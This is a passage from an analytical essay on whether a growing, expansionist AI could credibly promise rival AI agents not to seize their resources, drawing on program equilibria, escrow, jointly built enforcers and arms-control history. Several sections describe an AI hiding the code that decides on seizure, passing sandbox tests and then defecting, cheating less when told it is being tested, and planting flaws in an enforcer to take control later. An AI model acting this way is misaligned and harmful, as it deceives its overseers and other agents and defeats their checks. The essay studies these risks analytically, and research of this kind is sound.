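Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, although a few at low transparency cycled without settling.

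Caution works much like the acceptance threshold, which is higher for a satisfied agent with allies. The experiments suggest that an expansionist would have to reveal more of itself to persuade such an agent. But the transparency thresholds come from eight simple programs in a different game, so they can't be used to estimate how much more. They also depend on an assumption about the open problem of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

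An agent's credibility depends on which parts of its code it reveals, as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. They prove that in a stable outcome, such a player does whatever is best for it given what the other player does. An expansionist could therefore publish nearly all its code and gain no credibility if it hid the part that decides whether to seize. Tests have the same weakness if the expansionist can tell a test from the real situation.

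### Why readable code doesn't settle the terms

Readable code makes new deals possible, but the old outcomes can still occur. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pair of fixed actions that is stable without readable code stays stable at every level of transparency. For example, if the satisfied agent submits a program that always fights and the expansionist submits one that always seizes, neither can gain by changing only its own program.

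The new deals also vary widely. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it can secure when the others do all they can to limit its payoff. In his proof, all players submit the same program, which assigns each player its part in the chosen outcome. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs switch to actions that hold it to its threat point. A generous deal and a harsh one can therefore be equally stable.

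In the trust game, a satisfied agent without allies can always fight, so its threat point is 3.8. A full guarantee gives it 10, but an expansionist could write a program that leaves it only 0.125 of its 0.4 units in each period after the first. The satisfied agent can verify this promise and would get 3.81 by accepting it, slightly more than by fighting. The expansionist would get about 8.5 instead of 6. Readable code makes this promise credible, but the promise still lets the expansionist take more than two-thirds of the agent's holdings. If the agent had allies, the expansionist would have to leave it just over three-quarters of them.

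The expansionist could also use a lottery. A satisfied agent without allies would only just accept a program that spared all the holdings with a probability of 26 per cent and seized them otherwise. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) separates cases where the reader can predict a program's random choices from cases where it can't. If the reader can't, the program may spare the holdings in a single sandbox run and then seize them in reality.

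An agent can even be worse off because it can read another's code. In one example from Kovařík and colleagues, the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when neither can read the other's code. If the reader always checks the other player's program, it gets 1 and the other player gets 2. The other player can now commit to a move that would otherwise be foolish, and the reader has to choose its best reply to that move. An expansionist that showed its code to a satisfied agent would have the same advantage if the satisfied agent simply chose its best reply.

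The satisfied agent can resist by committing too, for example to a program that stands aside only if it can prove that the expansionist will spare *all* the satisfied agent's holdings. The expansionist then does best by giving the full guarantee, which gets it 6 rather than the 5.8 it would get by fighting. But if the expansionist has already committed to leaving only 0.125 units, the two programs will fight, and both agents will be worse off. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods turn other games into bargaining problems of this kind without showing how to resolve them.

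The satisfied agent could be less rigid and refuse unfair offers just often enough that the expansionist gains nothing by making them. Suppose it considers the full guarantee fair and the expansionist offers to leave it 0.35 units. Without allies, it would have to refuse at least 69 per cent of the time, even though accepting would be worth 8.9 to it and fighting only 3.8. With allies, refusing 10 per cent of the time would be enough, because each fight would hurt the expansionist much more. This approach limits the damage from slight disagreements about what is fair, but it doesn't define fairness.

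*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial remedy in which each agent adds a renegotiation step to its program. If the original programs would lead to a fight, the agents can switch to an outcome that is better for both. The change is "safe" because no agent ever does worse than it would have under the original programs. This could prevent a fight over incompatible demands, but the expansionist and the satisfied agent would prefer different outcomes among the many that are better than fighting.

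The three satisfied agents could also use these methods among themselves. Each could submit a program that fights the expansionist if it can prove that the other two will, so none would have to fear that another might desert. Either an alliance of all three or a set of separate guarantees could then be stable. Barasz and colleagues list coalitions as an open problem, and note that it is easier to imagine two agents using each other's code to cooperate than three using it to agree on how to divide a prize.

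## Could real AI systems give and check such a guarantee?

Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other's code need a setting in which each program runs exactly as written. The rules of a game can ensure this. A real expansionist would be a large AI system that ran on its own machines, kept changing and built other systems. Before trusting its guarantee, a satisfied agent would have to check that:

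1. the program it has read really decides what the expansionist does;
2. the promise binds the expansionist's copies, successors and later versions;
3. the promise still holds in situations that nobody foresaw;
4. the expansionist can't ruin the holdings without taking them.

### Does the published program control the expansionist?

An expansionist could publish a short program like GUARANTEE and then ignore it. To rule this out, the satisfied agent would have to inspect the expansionist's machines as well as its code, and make sure that the expansionist had no other machines hidden elsewhere.

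Even a complete inspection could come too late. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses how an agent could secretly change its surroundings and then rebuild itself so that anyone could read its mind. The inspectors would find no plan to seize anything, even if a machine the agent had launched a month earlier was already carrying out the seizure.

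The expansionist could also hand over its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. But other agents would struggle to interpret them, and Lin and colleagues add that different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Even if the agent ran on readable code, Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. An agent can still prove things about a particular program, especially one whose author made it easy to check.

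The expansionist might therefore let one small, readable module make every decision about other agents' holdings. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, because an agent could use a trustworthy module in underhanded ways. For example, the module would have to rely on the rest of the expansionist for information about the world. If the rest of the expansionist falsely reported that a satisfied agent's data centre was abandoned, the module would approve its capture.

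### Does the promise bind what the expansionist becomes?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should think of an AI and its much smarter later version as two different people. They point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. They warn against taking the analogy too far, but they think a young AI could make a sincere promise and be wrong about how it would later think. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore show only that the expansionist believed it would keep its promise.

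The promise could require the expansionist to let the satisfied agent inspect every new version of it before that version runs. This would give the satisfied agent a veto over the expansionist's growth, and the expansionist might want to update itself daily. Each version could also be harder to understand than the last. Once the expansionist was strong enough to ignore the veto, the satisfied agent would be relying on the last version it had managed to check.

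### Does it hold when something unexpected happens?

Some people have suggested using a theorem prover to guarantee that an AI will behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no known theorem is both provable for an AI in an unknown environment and strong enough to mean that the AI will be good for everyone. The satisfied agent has a smaller version of this problem. It might be able to prove that a program never issues a command to seize the agent's machines. But to prove that the program's actions will never cause the agent to lose them, it would also need an accurate description of the world in which the program acts.

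Suppose the expansionist promises not to take agent A's holdings. Agent C then captures A's 20 units, and the expansionist defeats C and takes the units from C rather than from A. A guarantee that didn't cover this case would let the expansionist keep them, and might even encourage it to provoke such wars.

A very simple mechanism is easier to check. Leskelä cites a Cold War system, presumably built by the Soviet Union, that could launch a retaliatory nuclear strike based on sensor readings alone. But simple mechanisms can't represent complicated agreements, and their designers have to anticipate everything that might set them off. Unusual weather, for example, has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. The satisfied agent therefore has to choose between a rigid promise that leaves some cases out and a flexible one that lets the expansionist decide how to handle those cases.

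### Can holdings be ruined without being taken?

An expansionist could harm a satisfied agent without breaking its promise, because owners can suffer even if nobody touches their property, as in Assadi's Alaska example. Suppose a tenth of the agent's machines wear out every year, and the expansionist has absorbed everyone who makes replacements. If it refuses to sell any, the agent will have only 35 per cent of its machines left after ten years. The expansionist could also buy up the local electricity supply, or sell to the agent only at ruinous prices.

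The expansionist could instead promise a result, such as enough working hardware and power to run the satisfied agent at its present level. This would close most of the gaps, but it would also make the expansionist responsible for losses from earthquakes, thefts by others and the satisfied agent's own mistakes. The expansionist would then have to supply resources as well as refrain from taking them. Such a promise is also harder to verify in advance, because the result depends on much more than the expansionist's code.

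### What if the checker is less capable than the promiser?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle to a deal between humans and a young AI is that humans can't tell which AIs would keep their promises. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell which cars work should buy only if more than 80 per cent of the cars on offer do.

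This looks like the satisfied agent's acceptance threshold, except that some salesmen can tell which customers know about cars, and they bring out the broken cars for everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would be most like these salesmen, keeping its deals with agents that could recognise a promise-breaker and cheating the rest.

The satisfied agent's skill at checking therefore affects both whether it believes the promise and whether the expansionist keeps it. The expansionist has a reason to become a promise-keeper only if the satisfied agent would have detected a promise-breaker and fought it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two superintelligences might be able to bind each other this way, but that humans could not take part.

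A satisfied AI agent is somewhere in between, but it has to predict the behaviour of a much more capable successor. It can't safely ask the expansionist for help. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI clever enough to design strong safeguards could also make them easy to bypass later, and that its tools for detecting lies might not work. A formal proof is safer because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the satisfied agent would still have to judge whether the proven statement covered everything it cared about, and a more capable opponent might notice a gap the agent had missed.

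Assadi's doubts about mutual inspection apply to very capable AIs too. He describes neural networks as "opaque even to themselves" and thinks they resemble biological brains more than software that can be formally verified. If he is right, two superintelligences built from such networks would find it about as hard to inspect each other as weaker agents do, which would reduce their advantage in making credible commitments. The expansionist might not even know whether it would keep its own promise.

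Leskelä uses the nematode worm *C. elegans* to illustrate how little a large advantage in brainpower may help in understanding another agent. The worm has 302 neurons, and humans, with about 86 billion, still can't fully explain its behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, while an AI that shared its weights would reveal the strength of every connection. Leskelä expects that even a much more capable judge would have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

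Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about later AIs. Leskelä suggests that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because transparent agents can make more deals. Early AIs would then be poor at making commitments and their successors much better. This is the wrong order for the guarantee, because the expansionist needs the most credibility at the start.

### Would satisfied agents fall behind?

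A satisfied agent has less reason to grow than an expansionist. If the expansionist in the four-agent world grew by 10 per cent a year and a satisfied agent stayed at 20 units, the expansionist's advantage would rise from twofold to about fivefold in ten years.

However, the satisfied agent only has to stay good enough at checking, not match the expansionist in everything, and it could share the work with the other satisfied agents. Whether this is feasible depends on whether it is harder for an agent to hide its intentions or for others to detect them, which Leskelä leaves open. A smaller agent could keep up for a long time if detection takes far fewer resources than concealment, but if it takes about as many, the expansionist will eventually be able to hide whatever it likes.

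Checking also uses resources that the satisfied agent needs for its goals. An agent with exactly enough would have to acquire more or leave some of its goals unmet.

### Which methods of commitment are available?

Leskelä looks for methods that would work for many kinds of promise and many AI designs, without using more resources than the resulting deals are worth. None of the methods examined clearly meets all three conditions.

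| Method | How an expansionist might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable minds | It redesigns itself so that others can follow its reasoning | It may have rigged its surroundings first |
| A central arbitrator | It lets a far more capable AI judge whether it is sincere | The arbitrator needs a lot of computing power and must keep growing |
| Networks of trust | An agent that understands it vouches for it to others | Suitable go-betweens may not exist |
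| Automatic devices | It sets up a simple mechanism that it can't easily stop | The device can't handle complex terms or surprises |
| Delegation | It hands the decision to an agent with different goals | The delegate may be just as hard to read |
| Reputation and punishment | It keeps small promises where others can see | It may be honest only while the stakes are low |

A network of trust could help a satisfied agent that doesn't understand the expansionist. Suppose agent A has dealt for years with agent B, which has much the same design as the expansionist and can follow its reasoning. A could then rely on B's judgement. But trust weakens with each link in the chain. If each link is 90 per cent reliable, a chain of three is about 73 per cent reliable, which is roughly the least that a satisfied agent with allies would accept. The expansionist could also offer B better terms in return for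 vouching for it.

Leskelä thinks AIs will generally find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Checking a commitment often takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they are better suited to carrying out destructive threats than to enforcing detailed agreements. The guarantee combines a promise to spare agents that stand aside with an implied threat against those that don't. An expansionist that had only simple devices might therefore make its threat believable but not its promise.

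### Commitments made in stages

Agents can make commitments at different times. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AIs that do this before they bargain over a resource. Each will choose a program to bargain for it. Until both know which program the other has chosen, each can commit to limits on its own program, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The programs then exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each does what it said it would do if there were no deal, which may mean fighting.

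An early commitment can be partial. An agent might rule out accepting less than half of the resource and decide everything else later. It might also leave its remaining decisions to a successor that it has trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni thinks an agent may want to make some commitments early but wait to choose a full program until it has learned more.

A real guarantee might well develop this way. The expansionist could commit today to making all its successors respect other agents' holdings, and a successor could decide next year what counts as holdings. But the satisfied agent has to decide whether to accept today, while it still has allies, so it would be accepting a promise whose most important terms a stronger agent would set later.

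DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might refuse to hear about the other's commitments. Suppose the expansionist wants to commit to leaving the satisfied agent less than a third of its holdings. This helps the expansionist only if the satisfied agent learns of the commitment and gives in. If the satisfied agent can't yet commit to insisting on full protection, it could stop receiving information about the expansionist's commitments and make sure the expansionist knows this. The risk is that the expansionist might do the same, and both might then commit to demands that lead to a fight. The satisfied agent would also miss evidence that the guarantee was genuine.

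The model allows for damaging mistakes, because it doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. But it does assume that every commitment is fully credible. DiGiovanni accepts that real commitments will often be less certain, and doubts that this would greatly change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. Credibility matters a great deal to a satisfied agent, though, and the model doesn't explain how an expansionist could make its commitment credible.

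### What happens when language models read each other's programs?

Researchers have begun to test how well language models understand programs that other agents might use. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

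The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable.

To see what such accuracy could be worth, suppose a satisfied agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an expansionist's program will keep the promise. It then reads the code, with 88 per cent accuracy on honest and dishonest programs alike, and concludes that the program is honest. It should raise its estimate to

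$$\frac{0.1\times0.88}{0.1\times0.88+0.9\times0.12}\approx0.45$$

This is enough for a satisfied agent without allies, which needs 25 per cent, but not for one with allies, which needs 73 per cent. A real expansionist would probably be harder to read, since it could write its program to fool the reader. A ten-round prediction would also miss a program like SEIZE_LATER if the expansionist took more than ten rounds to grow strong.

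Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other in two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid. Each player has a colour and loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone, which resembles keeping the guarantee on a small scale.

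The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten stages, and between stages each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents and were the only type that regularly wrote code meant mainly to mislead. But they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types, but the exploitation was moderate.

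The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the simple score-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. This is some evidence that restrained agents can fall behind, though it depends on the game. The cooperative agents still wanted as many points as possible, so they were not satisfied agents.

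The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on what their opponents had already done. Relying on past behavior makes sense in a game with many similar stages, but a satisfied agent that wrongly trusts the expansionist may not get another chance to protect its holdings.

Lin and colleagues had language models repeatedly improve a program in response to another player's code, using the game's payoffs and automatic tests as feedback. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Players in such games have much more closely aligned interests than an expansionist and an agent whose holdings it wants.

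In all these experiments, the game software runs the programs that the models submit. The results therefore show how well a model can understand and respond to code, but not whether a published program would control the AI that wrote it.

### Do tests predict later conduct?

A satisfied agent that couldn't interpret the expansionist's weights could still test a copy of it in invented situations, including one where the copy was strong enough to seize everything. Such a test reveals little if the copy recognises that it is being tested, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

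A model can behave very differently when its task is described as a test. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with two of Anthropic's models, using a task on which they often cheated. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

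Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. It examined transcripts of its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in 43 per cent of them, found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a significant choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

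Anthropic can at least study the inside of its own models, but a satisfied agent might have to test an expansionist rival that was more capable than itself and had a strong incentive to pass. To learn what the rival would do after winning, the satisfied agent would have to simulate a victory convincingly enough to fool it.

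## Could escrow or a jointly built enforcer hold the expansionist to its word?

If a satisfied agent can't find out what the expansionist will want after it has grown, it can ask the expansionist to put something at risk now. In *escrow*, the expansionist places assets with a third party, the custodian, and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. The parties could also design an AI together and give it enough power to carry out the deal. Some writers call this *jointly built enforcer* a treaty bot. Either arrangement could make the promise credible even if the expansionist had no scruples.

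### How large would the bond have to be?

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears he will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but can't make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The secret would serve as a hostage, economists' term for anything valuable that a party puts at risk to back a promise.

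Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, adds a hostage to the trust game. Before the other player decides whether to trust it, the player making the promise can post something that it will lose if it cheats. If cheating is worth *T* to that player and keeping its word is worth *R*, a hostage worth *H* is enough when

$$H > T - R$$

In the worked example, the expansionist has a 0.9 chance of winning after it has grown, so attacking is worth 8.8 to it and peace is worth 6. To deter an attack, the bond must exceed the difference of 2.8, which is 47 per cent of the value of the expansionist's holdings. If its chance of winning rises to 0.99, attacking is worth 9.7 and the bond must exceed 3.7, or 62 per cent of its holdings.

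These figures assume that the expansionist loses the bond on top of whatever happens in the war. If it would lose the bond in a defeat anyway, the forfeit is an extra penalty only if it wins, and the first figure rises to 3.1, or 52 per cent.

Even that is too low, because the expansionist can take the holdings without a war. Suppose it has posted a bond of 3.2. It can break its promise in some trivial way, lose the bond, and then threaten to attack when it has no bond left to lose. As before, the satisfied agent would rather keep 0.032 units per period than fight. The other 0.968 units per period are worth 9.68 to the expansionist, or 6.48 after subtracting the lost bond, which is still better than 6. The bond therefore has to exceed 3.68.

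If the expansionist had a 0.99 chance of winning, the satisfied agent would surrender everything, and the bond would have to exceed 4, or 67 per cent of the expansionist's holdings. The satisfied agent owns only 4, so the expansionist can never gain more than that by betraying it. A bond slightly above 4 would therefore be enough however strong the expansionist became, provided that it would lose the bond if it broke its promise.

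Schelling argues that when a rival can do harm in small steps, threatening a small penalty for each step is more believable than threatening one huge penalty at some critical point. This suggests a better design for the bond, in which the expansionist could forfeit slightly more than one unit for each unit it took. It would then gain nothing by a trivial breach, and nobody would have to decide whether a minor theft justified forfeiting the whole bond.

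An expansionist would struggle to post bonds of this size. In the four-agent world, its 40 units could fully cover its promises to only two of its three neighbours. Pledging the same 40 units to all three wouldn't work, because the expansionist could betray them all at once and gain 60.

The guarantee also has no end date. If the expansionist got its bond back, nothing would hold it to its word, but if it could never benefit from the bond again, it would lose nothing by forfeiting it. The custodian would therefore have to run the pledged machines and pass their income to the expansionist for as long as the promise held. For a bond worth 4 units, the machines would have to yield 0.4 units per period.

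Raub points out that a player will post a hostage only if it loses less by doing so than it gains from being trusted. The expansionist gains just 0.2 from a deal with a satisfied agent that has no allies. A custodian that ran the machines badly and lost 5 per cent of their income would wipe out that gain. If the satisfied agent has allies, the expansionist gains 4.2 and could still benefit from the deal with a very wasteful custodian.

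### Who could hold the bond?

The expansionist will be most tempted to break its promise when it is strongest, so the custodian must be able to keep the bond from it even then. If the expansionist had a one-in-three chance of taking the bond back, a bond large enough to protect holdings worth 4 would have to be worth 6, which is everything the expansionist owns. If the chance were any higher, no bond it could post would be large enough. Escrow therefore moves the commitment problem from the satisfied agent to the custodian, since a custodian too weak to resist the expansionist adds little to the promise, and one strong enough to resist could simply protect the satisfied agent.

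A good hostage is worth a lot to its giver, but the custodian also has to place little value on it, so that it isn't tempted to keep it. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how hostages can support trade between parties who might otherwise exploit each other. Parisi (2017) explains Williamson's "ugly princess" analogy, in which a besieged king who must hand over a daughter gives up the uglier one because her captors will be less tempted to keep her.

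By this standard, satisfied agents are good custodians, because they have little reason to invent a breach and keep the bond. But the expansionist would have to be sure they were satisfied, and they would have to be strong enough to keep the bond safe. Parisi also notes the opposite difficulty, that the holder may not know how much the hostage is worth to its giver. For example, an expansionist could pledge machines it was about to replace.

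A custodian that doesn't want the bond may not bother to enforce the forfeit. An online summary of Williamson's paper includes the objection that a holder will return or destroy a hostage depending on what suits it at the time, regardless of any agreement. Destroying the bond won't recover the satisfied agent's holdings after the expansionist has seized them.

The expansionist can also pay the custodian to release the bond. Schelling describes a man who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it, so that the seller has to accept his price. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, an expansionist that had forfeited a bond worth 4 could offer the custodian 0.5 to return it. If the custodian would otherwise get nothing, it should accept, and the penalty would shrink to 0.5.

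### Would more custodians help?

Schelling suggests making the bet with many people, since it could be impractical to negotiate with all of them. But dividing the bond doesn't make it safer from force. If the expansionist has a 90 per cent chance of capturing each of 20 equal shares, it will recover 90 per cent of the bond on average.

More custodians help if each one can destroy the entire bond, for example by erasing its part of a key that the machines need to run. If the expansionist has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 custodians, it has only a 12 per cent chance of stopping them all. A bond of about 4.6 would then protect holdings worth 4. Bribery would also work only if all 20 custodians accepted.

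This makes accidents more likely, however. If each custodian had a 1 per cent chance per period of erasing its part by mistake, the expansionist would have an 18 per cent chance of losing its bond in any period, even if it kept its word. Its expected loss in the first period alone would be about 0.8, four times what it gains from a deal with a satisfied agent that has no allies. Raub finds that this kind of bad luck limits how large a hostage a player will post.

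There may not be 20 independent custodians, either. In the four-agent world the only candidates are the satisfied agents, and the expansionist could offer each of them separate terms for staying quiet. Absorbing a satisfied agent would also remove a custodian.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals between great powers and between individuals, describes a way to enforce a deal without outside custodians. Each party would install AI-controlled systems that could damage it badly enough to deter it from breaking the deal, and the other parties would inspect those systems. The expansionist would then have no custodian to overpower or bribe. But the others would have to verify that it couldn't disable its systems, so they would again face the difficulty of inspecting a more capable agent.

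### Could the holdings become worthless when seized?

If betrayal is less rewarding, a smaller bond is enough to deter it. Schelling notes that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Two firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may redesign their products so that the products won't sell there.

A satisfied agent could similarly build machines that run only its own software. If seized machines lost nine-tenths of their value to the expansionist, the gain from taking them would fall from 4 to 0.4, and a bond slightly above 0.4, or 7 per cent of the expansionist's holdings, would be enough. The satisfied agent would give up little by making its machines hard to resell, because it never planned to sell them. Restricting the software is less drastic than setting the machines to erase themselves, and it works even if the expansionist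 takes them one at a time.

The method works best for specialised equipment. An expansionist could still use the electricity supply, the site and the raw materials, and if it wanted those most, the redesign would achieve little. It might also learn to run the machines. The satisfied agent has to estimate how much the machines will be worth to a future expansionist with better engineers than any alive today, and if its estimate is too low, the bond will be too small.

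### Giving up the means of attack

So far the expansionist has pledged wealth, which it wants most, but it might prefer to give up weapons. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that frightens its neighbours doesn't make itself less dangerous before they attack. He extends the standard model of a power shift so that the two states negotiate over military resources, which affect only their chances of winning a war, as well as territory, which they value for itself. War then never occurs in the model, however large or fast the shift would have been.

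In the worked example, an attack is worth 10*p* − 0.2 to the expansionist, where *p* is its chance of winning, and peace is worth 6. For peace to be worth more, the expansionist would have to give up enough weapons to keep *p* below 0.62. It could keep all its wealth, and nobody would have to guard a bond.

That would prevent an outright attack, but not the gradual taking in Fearon's model, where the victim has to start the war. If *p* were 0.62, the satisfied agent would give up as much as 64 per cent of its holdings before fighting. For it to fight over the loss of a tenth, *p* would have to be below 0.08. So the expansionist would have to give up nearly all its means of attack, or at least those it could use for small seizures.

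States have made concessions of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, and Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted limits too. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could impose fines but had no army. Chadefaux thinks its main value was early warning, since a country could not secretly divert enough steel to rearm. Unlike the peace terms of 1919, the authority let Germany's economy grow.

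The record is mixed, though. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and seven years later it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Many in the Japanese army and on the political right had seen the naval limits as a betrayal, and in 1930 the prime minister who signed a follow-up treaty was shot.

Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which giving up power fails, and three of them matter for AI agents:

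- **Some abilities are impossible to hand over.** A state can scrap a ship but not its knowledge or experience. Chadefaux thinks this is a minor problem, because intangible strengths mostly multiply material ones, so a state can compensate by giving up more equipment. But if skill and equipment contribute equally to power, an agent whose skill grows a hundredfold has to reduce its equipment to a hundredth. Deleting software also proves little if the agent may have kept a copy.
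- **Wealth may itself be power.** A computer can run a factory or plan an invasion. When the same resource serves both purposes, Chadefaux finds that war can return if one side cares more about the future than the other. The most dangerous combination is a patient declining side and an impatient rising one. An expansionist with very long-term goals might be patient enough to make large concessions now, but in the model it would do so because it expected to recover them later.
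- **Disarming exposes an agent to others.** If the expansionist gives up weapons to reassure one satisfied agent, it also becomes weaker against the other two. Chadefaux shows that a state in this position may prefer to fight. His model has three players and rules out alliances, which are exactly what an expansionist fears.

An agent that could separate attack from defence would avoid much of this last difficulty. Demilitarised zones do this by keeping troops away from a border without disbanding them. The expansionist could keep the defences around its own data centres and give up everything that could reach those of its neighbours. Separating the two would be harder with software that an agent can use both to find weaknesses in its own systems and to exploit them in other agents' systems.

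### Building an enforcer together

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could create a custodian they both trusted by supervising the construction of a third superintelligence. They would hand it power a little at a time until it was strong enough to carry out the deal itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers sealing an alliance through a marriage and a child, except that the superintelligences would understand their creation in detail.

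Carrying out a deal in small steps limits what each side can lose. Schelling illustrates this with two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns giving small sums, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one payment.

Unlike a simple bond, an enforcer could interpret terms that nobody had spelled out and answer a small theft with a small penalty. But it would need resources to be strong, and most of them would have to come from the expansionist, because the satisfied agents in the four-agent world have only what they need.

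The expansionist has a 30 per cent chance of defeating all three satisfied agents and taking all 100 units. If the war destroyed little, fighting would be worth about 30 units to it, so it would permanently give the enforcer no more than about 10 of its 40. The enforcer would then have 10 units against the expansionist's 30, and would need a satisfied agent's help to match it. The expansionist might transfer control of more machines if it could keep their income, but machines enforcing a treaty can't earn much.

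Growth makes this worse, because an enforcer that stayed at 10 units would fall further behind every year. The deal would have to give the enforcer a share of all new growth, and the enforcer would have to be strong enough to collect it. Until then, the satisfied agents couldn't safely end their alliance.

Guive Assadi raises two objections to treaty bots. One party could secretly plant a flaw during construction and use it later to take control, and a less sophisticated party may be unable to design the enforcer or inspect it properly. Both weaknesses favour the expansionist if it is the most capable party.

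The weaker, satisfied agents could build the enforcer and let the expansionist inspect it. The expansionist could find any trap they had set for it and would have no chance to plant its own. But it might also notice an honest mistake, say nothing, and exploit it after the satisfied agents had stopped balancing against it. They could reward it for reporting flaws, but a flaw that gave it control of the enforcer would be worth more than any reward they could offer.

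Forethought is more hopeful, though it accepts that no world police force has ever been feasible, because everyone would compete to capture one strong enough to matter. An AI enforcer might avoid this problem if its designers could make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check. But Forethought says only that this is possible in principle, and the people in charge might find such a system too strange and untested to rely on.

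### Why the enforcer has to come first

An arrangement to restrain the expansionist must be ready before the expansionist can ignore it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models this problem for two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

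A state has some reason not to cheat if it expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause. But this fear doesn't stop a state that cheats only to get AGI first, so its rival must be able to detect and punish the cheating. As AGI approaches, less time remains for punishment. RAND concludes that shortly before AGI, only measures tied to what happens afterward may still deter cheating. It recommends developing these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

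The worked example shows how quickly such a threat can weaken. Suppose other agents would respond to a betrayal by ending trade that is worth 0.5 units per period to the expansionist for as long as it needs them. If it would need them for eight more periods, the lost trade would be worth 2.85, slightly more than the 2.8 it could gain by attacking. With one period left, the lost trade would be worth only 0.5. A bond that the expansionist would forfeit even after winning wouldn't weaken in this way, and neither would an enforcer that was still strong enough to act.

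The two states RAND considers are each deciding whether to hold back from a race, whereas the guarantee lets the expansionist keep growing. The satisfied agents have a harder task because they must restrain an agent that has already won. RAND also finds that a state can't prove it is complying if it doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing. An expansionist made of many semi-independent systems would have the same problem, even if it meant to keep its word.

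### What would a lasting agreement need?

Forethought considers how the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Suppose each has 10 units now, and a race would leave the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If a state values each doubling of its wealth equally, an even chance of winning is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both states would much rather have a guaranteed 5,000.

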